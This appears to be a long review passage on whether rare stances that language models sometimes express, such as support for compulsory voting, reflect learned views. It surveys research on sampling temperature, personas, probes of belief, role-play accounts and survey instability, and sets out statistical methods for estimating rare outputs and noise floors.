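Yao tested this fairly directly in *More Is Not More* (2026), using 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots about subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Seven chat models answered each question 20 times. Another model extracted every statement that a reader could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts and practical advice. Human checkers judged 98.2% of 398 sampled statements to be correct. Yao's main measure was the embedding diversity of the extracted statements.

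Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and instructing the model to consider diverse perspectives both had negligible effects on the diversity of opinions. Giving the model one of five personality descriptions at each call worked best of the four simple methods. A one-sentence persona, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased diversity about 2.5 times as much as the personality descriptions did. Adding more detail did not reliably help. For three of the seven models, adding a name, age, race, gender and location left opinions less diverse than the occupation alone. Biographies of about 150 words, the richest personas in the study, produced 13.6% more diversity than no persona.

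Yao concedes that the measure could reward opinions that are off topic or implausible. This flaw can't explain the result for temperature, since any extra noise at 1.0 would have raised the score. It could explain part of the gain from personas, if a model playing a teacher brings up classrooms regardless of the question.

A more serious problem is that 20 answers may be too few to catch a rare stance. If a chat model opens with a dissenting word 0.1% of the time at T = 1, 20 answers have only a 2% chance of including one that does, and the chance is even smaller at T = 0.7, so both settings would look equally uniform. Chat models may really be this one-sided. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred the values behind ten long answers to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 0.9. The answers agreed with one another more closely after alignment, which is further training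 to make a model follow human preferences.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result for online comments in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026). They had language models write comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos about news, pop culture and technology, and compared these with comments people left in 2018 and 2019. Varying the decoding settings of a single model brought only marginal, statistically insignificant gains in variety over a baseline that already used a temperature of 1. Combining around 15 models helped more. So did telling the model what to comment on, although the researchers took these pointers from the human comments, which gave the model part of the answer. The human comments were still the most varied. The measures covered meaning, style, sentiment and humour, but not which side of an argument a comment took.

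### When the model writes for a whole crowd

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared real people's choices with those of participants simulated by GPT-4.1. The real choices came from 29 commercial tests in which 2,073 people chose between designs, such as app layouts and icons, in 78 tasks. At a temperature of 1, the simulated choices differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of tasks. The share was 41% when the temperature was lowered to 0.2 and 38% when top-p was lowered to 0.2 instead, but neither change was significant.

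The simulated choices were more varied than the real ones. On a scale where 0 means that everyone picks the same design and 1 means an even split, the model averaged 0.93 and the real participants 0.86. At a lower temperature, the model still scored 0.94, probably because it wrote its answers in batches of 20 after reading a description of the whole audience. A model that has already written "A" several times can write "B" next because it is describing a crowd, so it can produce varied answers within one text even at a low temperature. When Kuric and colleagues gave each simulated person a separate conversation and persona, the score fell to 0.28, and the choices differed from the real ones in 91% of tasks.

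Yao found that personas increase diversity, but that study used a different baseline. It compared 20 separate calls with a persona to 20 without one, while Kuric and colleagues compared separate personas to a single description of a crowd. Both results are possible if a persona adds some variety to separate calls, but less than a model produces when it writes out a range of answers. That range may be invented, so an even split between two designs is weak evidence of what people prefer.

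### Political choices

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used 39,820 choices between pairs of policy proposals, 20 from each of 1,991 Chilean adults. They gave nine open models each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and had the models make the same choices. They then fitted a two-dimensional map that places people who choose alike close together. On this map, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4% to 6.2% of the variance of the real people's.

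The grid included temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, and raising the temperature did not consistently improve the match with the real population. Each model made each choice only once at each setting, so the study cannot show how probable its minority choices were. Some of the compression also comes from the study's design. The model receives the same description for two people of the same age, sex and politics, so at a temperature of 0 it must give them the same answer to the same question.

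A smaller experiment did find an effect of temperature on ideology. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), Salari, Amamou and colleagues gave four models articles that either promoted unapproved COVID-19 treatments or followed official standards, then measured how closely the models' answers resembled each kind of article at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. With articles supplied, the resemblance was generally weakest at 0.1. On the measure based on meaning, the effect size was 0.19 for temperature and 0.64 for whether the prompt described the ideology. This shows that temperature can alter how strongly a model takes up a position it has just read, but not that a higher temperature brings out positions absent from the prompt.

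### Book reviews at a temperature of 1.5

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek tested a higher temperature in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026). For each of 100 books, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into topics, then checked how many of the topics appeared at least once in reviews written by each of five models. They compared a temperature of 0.7 with one of 1.5 and with personas. For ten of the books, they also compared the models' star ratings.

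| Model | Topics covered at 0.7 | At 1.5 | With personas | Mean rating at 0.7 | At 1.5 | With personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 51.9% | 65.5% | 4.07 | 4.09 | 3.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 76.9% | 97.9% | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 76.1% | 92.2% | 4.11 | 4.08 | 3.58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 3.11 | 3.15 | 3.21 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 4.16 | 4.20 | 3.64 |

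The higher temperature increased topic coverage in every model, by 5 to 15 percentage points. According to the paper's text, personas did better than temperature for all models, but its figures show the opposite for the two OLMo models.

Covering more topics does not necessarily mean covering more stances, since a reader who loved the ending and one who hated it have both covered the ending. Majer and colleagues also describe an error in which praise and criticism were placed in the same group. Rambling can also raise coverage, because one sentence is enough to count a topic as covered. La Rosa saw text from models including Llama 3.1 8B break down into word fragments at temperature 1.3, so some of the extra topics Llama covered at 1.5 may come from rambling reviews.

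The star rating is the study's closest measure of stance. At temperature 1.5, no model's average rating moved by more than 0.06 stars, while personas moved four of the five by 0.38 stars or more. Three of those four moved much closer to the human average of 3.52. Ratings can spread in both directions without changing the average, and the spread did grow in the three open models. In OLMo 2 1B, the standard deviation rose from 0.73 to 0.99 stars, compared with 1.30 for people. Some of this increase may reflect real disagreement about the books, but a high temperature also makes the choice of a single-digit rating more random, whether or not the review supports it.

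### Evidence that looser sampling restores diversity

Wu and Farnia, in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), found that the sampling method had a much larger effect. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text of three model families and had the models continue them for two to four tokens. They then estimated the effective number of distinguishable continuations, excluding variety already present in the openings. The gap is the difference between this number and the number in the training text.

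| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.58 | 262.55 | 260.01 |
| Gap, greedy decoding | 119.70 | 86.16 | 80.65 |
| Gap, nucleus sampling | 51.27 | 30.31 | 30.39 |
| Gap, untruncated sampling | 41.27 | 20.76 | 21.51 |

For OLMo, untruncated sampling closes about two thirds of the gap that greedy decoding leaves. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that diversity kept rising as the temperature increased from 0.2 to 2.0. Reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2.0.

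These results are compatible with Yao's because the studies counted different things. Wu and Farnia's measure can count "left to the citizen" and "entirely voluntary" as two continuations, since two to four tokens are enough to tell them apart, even though they give the same answer. Yao's method discards much of the wording before measuring anything. So more permissive sampling could bring back many ways of saying no without producing any more yes answers.

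The range of settings also matters. Of OLMo's 78-point improvement, 68 points come from moving from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling, and only 10 from then removing the truncation. Yao's comparison started at a temperature of 0.7, after that first step. This can't be the whole explanation, since Fuentes-Jofre and Candia included a temperature of 0 and found no consistent benefit from raising it. The models also differ. Wu and Farnia had theirs continue ordinary text, whereas Yao tested chat models, whose further training may have made some stances too improbable for a modest rise in temperature to produce.

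### Very high temperatures

Few studies have tried settings at which a stance with a probability of 0.1% would become common, mainly because the text becomes incoherent before that point. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models to rate emotions, starting most of them at a temperature of 2.0, but most of their responses were incoherent. The study tested a Mistral model over a wider range of temperatures, and its ratings mostly shifted by negligible amounts. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures made survey answers more varied but also made more of them invalid. France and Albinsson, in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), went up to 1.8, but they were collecting what people associate with cities such as Las Vegas, which doesn't involve taking a stance.

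Multiple-choice tests avoid incoherent text, but a model that seems to turn moderate on one at a high temperature may only be answering at random. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four levels of agreement. They reconstructed its scoring and showed that random answers average out at the centre of the compass. A very high temperature would make the four options almost equally likely and so push every model towards the centre, whatever its views.

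When the answers come from a fixed list, a researcher who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need a high temperature to find rare ones. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated shoppers who could buy Pampers at 31 cents, with 1,000 runs at each temperature up to 1.8, beyond which the responses became nonsensical. It estimated the brand's market share both by counting the model's choices and by reading the probability the model gave to each option. At a temperature of 1, both methods gave nearly the same average, but the counts varied much more from run to run. With the probabilities, a researcher could detect a 0.1% chance of a yes directly, without producing any nonsense. In an essay, the probability of a stance is spread over countless texts, so the researcher has to draw samples or search for forks.

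## What would make a rare stance a learned view

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities may find that it gives "yes" a 4% chance when asked whether voting should be compulsory. The figure alone does not show the source of that 4%, which could be training text that favours compulsory voting, uncertainty about the question, a bias towards the first option on a list, or the small probability that training leaves on almost every word.

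### Three different claims

"The model has learned this view" can mean any of the following:

- Reproduction: some authors in the training text held the position, and the model reproduces it for that reason.
- Disposition: the model itself leans towards the position and keeps doing so when the question is repeated or reworded.
- Capacity: the model can argue for the position when someone asks it to.

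Capacity is the easiest to demonstrate, but it is weak evidence for the other two. A capable model can write a defence of compulsory voting for people born on a Tuesday. Probably no author ever held that position, and the model would not produce it in reply to a neutral question.

A model can also acquire a disposition that doesn't match that of the people who wrote its original training text. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The version trained only to predict text scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. The chat version, which Meta trained further on human preferences, scored below the human range on those three scales. The bleak outlook came from the later training, at least in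 this one pair of models.

A model can also reproduce a stance without being disposed towards it. If 4% of the people who wrote about compulsory voting in the training text favoured it, a model that matched them perfectly would still argue against it 96% of the time. Finding those supporters in the training text would not prove that a particular essay in favour came from them, since a chance draw of the word "compulsory" can lead to a very similar essay.

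A minority stance is also hard to count as a disposition. If a model says yes with probability p, two fresh samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 4%, the samples agree 92% of the time, almost always on no, so by the usual standard of stability the model firmly holds the majority view. A minority stance can at most be something the model is disposed to in certain contexts, or a small share that stays near 4% from one batch of samples to the next. A steady share is weak evidence by itself, because an error with a fixed probability also produces one.

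### Criteria for belief

One way to get past the samples is to look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a pattern in the model's activity that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. Researchers read such patterns with a probe, a small separate program that receives the model's internal numbers, but not the sentence, and predicts whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

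- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and survive rewording. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, its negation should read as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on the representation. If researchers switch the marking of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about rain, such as taking a newspaper.

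Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. One earlier probe got more than 80% of a set of common facts right, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. It had picked up some other property that correlated with truth in the original set.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. They argue that a system's training goal does not determine how the system achieves it. For example, evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people track the truth in some domains as a by-product.

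The criteria are harder to apply to opinions than to facts. Measuring accuracy requires known answers, and an opinion such as "voting should be compulsory" has none. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will". A researcher would have to fit the probe on settled facts and then trust it on opinions, which assumes uniformity. The pattern that marked truth in statements about cities changed when the statements were negated, which is weak evidence against that assumption.

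Others object to searching for an inner marking at all. *Dispositionalists* hold that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this position to AI agents. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief need no internal representation. They look inside models because, in 2024, a model's behaviour gave little evidence and its internals could be inspected. The first reason has weakened now that models carry out long tasks, and the second never applied to outside researchers without access to a model's weights.

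### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to look for the model's own beliefs. They describe the model and its sampler as a simulator that can play an endless range of characters. The simulator maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far instead of choosing one in advance, and each new sentence narrows the range.

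They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. On this account, an answer in favor of compulsory voting comes from a character the model is playing, and there is no speaker behind the characters who could hold that opinion.

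Shanahan and colleagues offer a behavioural test for false statements. When someone regenerates the reply several times, a model that is making things up will give answers with very different meanings, while a model playing an honest character with wrong information will give nearly the same answer each time. The test works for a model's usual answer but not for minority stances, because one yes among 25 replies counts as variation whether it came from a stray word or from a distinct character with settled opinions.

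The account's main limit is that it describes models before any fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues say that the effect of further training is unclear and that the line between simulator and character may start to break down. An experiment by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, suggests that the line does break down, at least for some kinds of training. They had models play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and used probes to test whether claims the character would have believed, but that are now known to be false, began to look true inside the model. One such claim was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

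They also put the false claims into the model's mouth and challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. For comparison, they tested a model with emergent misalignment, a condition in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift of false claims towards true | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
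|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet it seldom defended the character's beliefs, and the probe's reading hardly changed. Fuller character training, which used a written description of the character's worldview, produced about as much defence as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the internal shift. So stating a position, defending it and representing it as true do not always occur together. The comparison with the last row is loose because that model faced different claims, many of them about historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.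 All the claims were factual, so the experiment doesn't show how a probe would respond to an opinion.

Another reply is to treat the characters as having minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that attributing mental states to the character is an efficient way to predict and explain a conversation, and that lower-level descriptions don't provide one. On this view, the character's mind emerges between the user and one or more models. A "yes" could then be the character's real view, specific to that conversation, without being the model's. This account fits minority stances better than the search for a single belief per model, but it sets a low bar for having a view, since even a character created by a stray word would have views.

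### When people give unstable answers

Opinion researchers have argued about a very similar problem since the 1960s. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

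People's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers would have predicted less accurately. Converse concluded that the public consists of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answers at random because it has no opinion. Later writers call the random answers non-attitudes.

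If a fraction s of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip a coin between two sides, the share who stay on the same side is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

A share of 13 in 20 gives s = 30%, so the other 70 people in every hundred would be answering as if by coin flip. A quarter of them, about 18, would give the same answer in all three interviews by chance. More than a third of the people who never switched would therefore have no opinion. Converse pointed out that a researcher can estimate how many such people there are but cannot identify them.

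The two-group model fit almost perfectly for one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fit the other questions less well, and Converse suggested that a small third group had really changed their minds.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions. On this view people have real attitudes, but vague wording and vague answer categories add an error each time. If the attitude is τ and the errors are independent with equal variance, the correlation between any two interviews is

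$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

When error varies as much as attitudes do, the correlation between answers in two interviews is only 0.5, even though nobody has changed their mind. The correlation is also the same for any pair of interviews, so this explanation also fits the pattern that led Converse to his two groups. Achen estimated the vagueness and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

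Converse had anticipated the objection that the questions were poorly worded. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the wording was adequate for anyone who cared about the subject.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, dropped an assumption that both sides share, that a person with an opinion on an issue has only one. In their account, people hold a mixture of considerations, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. When asked a question, they average over whichever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind more easily. One teacher they interviewed called emphatically for more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

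When interviewers asked people to think aloud before answering, about three quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues. The model also explains why earlier questions affect answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% did when first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

The latest paper, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), casts doubt on all three explanations. Jenke and King asked people identical two-way questions twice in a single survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave different answers. Neither better wording nor putting the same priming question before both versions made a significant difference.

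Jenke and King told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing A is the best policy, but 45% of people chose less consistently. The researchers think much of the instability is randomness in human choice itself. A common form is probability matching, in which someone who is 75% sure of A chooses A about 75% of the time. Their evidence comes mainly from choices between hypothetical candidates in online surveys, where little is at stake.

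### What carries over to a model

Sampling at T = 1 is close to probability matching. A yes in 4% of samples may therefore reflect a slight pull towards yes within a single, mostly negative view, rather than a second view or an error. Zaller and Feldman's account also applies fairly well to language models, since earlier text in a conversation can make some reasons more prominent. For example, a prompt that mentions Australian elections could easily raise the share of yes answers.

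Converse could separate, in aggregate, people with stable opinions from people who answered at random, because the same people returned for each interview. But a thousand fresh samples from a model are neither a thousand people nor one person interviewed a thousand times. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that two runs from the same short description can produce two different people who both fit it. A trait that appears in one run persists only if it stays in the text given to the model next.

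Re-interviewing a language model is difficult. Jenke and King's measure assumes that people do not remember their first answer. A fresh sample meets this condition but loses any character the earlier sample had. Asking again in the same conversation keeps the character, but the first answer is then part of the model's input, and the model may simply stay consistent with it.

Models also lack much of the individual variation that surveys find in people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 artificial respondents, each from the attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey. Those attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers to 15 questions. In the models, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Running the same description again added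 only 12% as much variation as there is among people with the same attributes. Resampling a model is therefore a poor substitute for interviewing more people of the same kind.

Unlike Converse, a researcher studying a language model can control the randomness. With greedy decoding, the answer no longer depends on a random draw, so any change in it must come from a change in the prompt (or, in practice, from small numerical differences between runs). Greedy decoding does not remove the vagueness that concerned Achen. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about the people who rate model outputs for training. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers to the wrong question. Likewise, a model that reliably says yes to compulsory voting may be endorsing compulsory registration.

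Separating real preferences from empty answers can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### The mixture hypothesis

The role-play account has a mathematical version that makes a testable prediction. It treats the model's distribution over texts as a weighted sum of simpler distributions, one for each kind of author. *PICLe* (2024) gives an early statement of this idea, in which the prompt changes the weights, and Kang and colleagues use the same form for a model trained only to predict text. With a countable set of components,

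$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_k w_k(c)\,P_k(x\mid c)$$

Here c is the text so far, P_k is the distribution of texts from authors of kind k, and w_k(c) is the weight of that kind given c. On this hypothesis, a minority stance is a learned view if it belongs to a component P_k whose weight w_k(c) is small.

Suppose a conversation contains two questions, one about compulsory voting and one about compulsory national service. Let a_k and b_k be the probabilities that component k says yes to each, and suppose that the answers are independent once the component is fixed. Then

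$$P(a,b)=\sum_k w_k\,a_k\,b_k$$

If there is one rare component with weight w, labelled 1, and all other authors form a second component, labelled 0, the difference from independence is

$$P(a,b)-P(a)P(b)=w(1-w)(a_1-a_0)(b_1-b_0)$$

The difference is positive whenever the rare component favours both answers more than the rest do. For example, suppose authors with a strong sense of civic duty have a weight of 0.04 and say yes to each question with probability 0.9, while everyone else says yes with probability 0.01. Each yes then has a probability of 0.036 + 0.0096, or 0.0456. Both occur with probability 0.04 × 0.81 + 0.96 × 0.0001, or 0.0325. If the answers were independent, that probability would be 0.0456², or 0.0021. The two rare answers therefore appear together almost 16 times as often as they would if they were independent.

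With the same numbers, a yes on voting raises the weight of the civic-duty component from 4% to 79% within a conversation, so the chance of a yes on national service rises from 4.6% to 71%. In a new conversation, both return to their original values. The prediction is therefore that rare answers will be linked within one context but not across separate samples.

How often two rare answers occur together also depends on whether they come from the same component. If the yes on voting came from one rare component and the yes on national service from another, the two answers would occur together less often than chance.

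Permissive sampling weakens the signal because it produces more dissenting answers but makes them less consistent with one another. If each answer is a single word, yes or no, and the sampler uses T = 2, the chance of a yes on voting rises from 4.6% to 17.9%, and both answers are yes in 11% of conversations. If the answers were independent, both would be yes in 3.5% of conversations, so the ratio falls from 16 to about 3.

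The sampler also chooses individual words rather than components, so a "compulsory" sampled by chance can shift the model toward the civic-duty component just as much as one written by an author of that kind. If rare answers tend to occur together, that is evidence that the model has learned a cluster of opinions, but it cannot show whether a particular answer began by accident.

The hypothesis is informative only if a few components explain answers to many questions, because any distribution can be written as a mixture in which every text is its own component. Even then, a model might answer yes a second time only because it tends to repeat its previous answer, in which case it would also do so on unrelated questions.

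Chat models probably fit the hypothesis less well. Kang and colleagues argue that further training gives a model one consistent voice, which makes its personality largely independent of the conversation. They compared seven models before and after this training. The original models predicted human replies in dialogues about as well as their own, whereas the chat versions predicted their own far better. This shows that the original models match human text better, which a mixture would explain, but the match could also occur without one.

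Models' answers can also be more closely correlated than people's. Suchecki and Florès found that people's answers to their 15 questions varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, while the models' answers varied along about five. The prompts described the simulated respondents in detail, so the figures may not apply to a neutral question. Still, two rare answers that always appear together may reflect a stereotype of the people who hold them more than the opinions those people wrote down.

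### Four hard cases

Four kinds of answer are easy to misjudge in any test for learned views, whether the test involves repeating the question or comparing the reasons given.

A model can write a fluent argument without having a stable view behind it. For example, it might sample the word "compulsory" by chance and continue, "Compulsory voting gives politicians a reason to listen to the young and the poor, who often stay at home." This argument is sound enough to appear in a newspaper, but when the user then asks whether anything should happen to people who do not vote, the model opposes any obligation to take part. The model's ability to argue for compulsory voting is enough to explain the quoted sentence.

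A sample can express a real view in nonstandard prose. Another sample reads: "Everybody must to vote. My uncle he don't like it, but he have to go, so before he go he read about the candidates." The grammar is unusual, but the reason is clear: an obligation to vote leads people to inform themselves. The model may have learned both the opinion and the style from people who write this way, or a high temperature could have damaged a conventional sentence without changing its stance. By contrast, "Yes, because the ballot is older than its own Tuesday" is grammatical but gives no reason.

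**The order of the options can produce a rare answer.** Suppose a researcher lists "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. The model outputs "yes" 8% of the time when "yes" comes first and never when it comes second, which averages to 4%. Repeating only the prompts that list "yes" first would give a steady 8% and make the stance look stable. The model may even have learned in training to favour the first option. To count as a learned view, a stance must therefore come from structure that concerns the question itself. Ghafouri and colleagues would class this answer as a measurement artifact, a response that reflects how someone asked the question.

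A fluent text can contradict itself: "Voting should be compulsory, because a parliament that half the country ignored cannot speak for it. Since nobody should have to vote, the choice must remain with each citizen." A classifier that looks only at the opening would label this a yes. The cause could be a forking token between the two sentences. But people contradict themselves too. Zaller and Feldman cite an interview with a man who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he wanted more equality but was angry at people who refused to work. If a model wrote that it saw merit in both sides of compulsory voting and could not choose, the answer would be coherent and would count as neither a yes nor a no. The text above is degenerate because it asserts both sides as if the conflict were settled.

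## Stability: repeated samples and changed questions

A single sample cannot settle any of the four hard cases, so the first test uses many samples. A learned view should recur more often than error alone would produce it. It should also persist when the question changes in ways unrelated to its subject, such as listing "no" before "yes".

### How many samples

A stance with probability p is missing from n independent samples with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires

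$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If a stance has a probability of 1%, a researcher needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it once doesn't establish that it recurs, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice requires 473 samples. If the stance never appears in 299 samples, the researcher can conclude only that its probability is probably below 1%.

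For much rarer outputs, counting is hopeless. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. They gave small models random prompts and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top choice, for tokens where this happened between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. The more successful of their two approaches was importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution q that makes the rare event common, then corrects each result for how much q favoured it:

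$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and always took the most likely token, but the same idea applies to stances if the researcher knows where in the answer they diverge. Suppose a model opens its answer with "compulsory" only 0.1% of the time. Plain sampling needs 2,995 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one such opening. The researcher can instead start 100 answers with that word and let the model complete them. If 95 of them defend compulsory voting, this opening contributes 0.1% × 95%, or 0.095%, to the probability that the model defends it. This figure is a lower bound on that probability because it leaves out defences that begin another way.

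### A floor for error

To tell whether a stance recurs more often than it would through error alone, a researcher needs to estimate how often errors occur. One way is to add a nonsense answer to the list of options, such as "only for people born on a Tuesday". Samples with this answer are presumably mistakes. If mistakes are spread evenly across the options, the number of nonsense answers estimates how many mistakes each real option received.

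In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 60 texts read as yes, including the broken ones. If 20 texts choose the Tuesday option, the noise floor is 20 and an estimated 40 yes answers are real. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of 60 + 20, or 8.9, so the 95% range runs from about 23 to 57. With only 100 answers, the counts might be 6 and 2, and a split at least that favourable to yes would occur 14% of the time even if both options were equally likely.

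The weak point is the assumption that errors are spread evenly across the options. When a model's output goes wrong, "yes" may well be a more likely answer than a phrase about Tuesdays. If erroneous "yes" answers are three times as common as erroneous Tuesday answers, the floor is 60, and errors alone could explain all the apparent support for the minority view. Using several nonsense options of different lengths and rotating their positions gives some idea of how uneven the errors are.

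Permissive sampling also makes nonsense answers more frequent. In 1,000 draws from the six-word example at T = 1, "compulsory" appears about 80 times and "purple", which can serve as the nonsense option, about 10 times. At T = 2, the counts rise to 132 and 47. The gap grows from 70 to 85, but its standard error grows proportionally more, so the evidence that "compulsory" is more than noise gets slightly weaker.

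Noise floors can also be measured in other ways. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, repeated identical prompts and found that 3% of answers departed from the model's usual one. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) split human survey respondents into random halves and measured how much the halves differed, because even a perfect simulation would differ from the real data by about that much. Batches of model samples also differ by chance. If a model's true share of yes answers is 4%, two batches of 500 answers will differ by up to 2.4 percentage points 95% of the time. A rewording that seems to raise the share from 4% to 6% may therefore have had no effect.

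### Grouping answers by meaning

Before counting stances, someone has to decide which texts take the same one. The best-known automatic method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together.
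3. The researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or simply count them, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

If c is a group and x is the question, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all answers mean the same thing. It is 0.18 for the 940 coherent answers in the voting example (40 yes and 900 no), and would be 0.69 for an even split.

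Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw. For instance, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug may name one mutation in one sample and a different one in the next. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

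Two-way implication is too strict a test for grouping stances. "Yes, because turnout would rise" and "Yes, because voting is a duty" do not imply each other, so they form separate groups. Ten supporters of compulsory voting with ten different reasons would get the highest possible score, although they agree on the question. A researcher studying stances should group texts by the answer they give and ignore the reasons.

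Ten samples are also too few. A 4% stance is missing from ten samples 66% of the time, and Farquhar and colleagues also used top-k and top-p, which can remove its opening word altogether. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they saw only once. If n samples contain k groups, and f₁ of these appear only once, the estimated number of groups is

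$$\widehat{|S|}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Suppose eight answers are "no", one is "yes" and one is "only in national elections". The estimated number of positions is 3 × 10/8, or 3.75, which suggests about one more has yet to appear. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with another estimate and used the result to correct semantic entropy. For all five models and all four question sets, the corrected values from ten samples were closer than the usual ones to those from 100 samples.

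Under permissive sampling, the correction can overestimate the number of unseen positions. Incoherent texts rarely share a meaning, so each tends to form its own group, which raises the estimate. Researchers therefore need to remove incoherent texts before estimating how many positions they have missed.

### Why spread does not reveal its source

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so 40 careful defences of compulsory voting and 40 accidental outputs that read as yes both give an entropy of 0.18.

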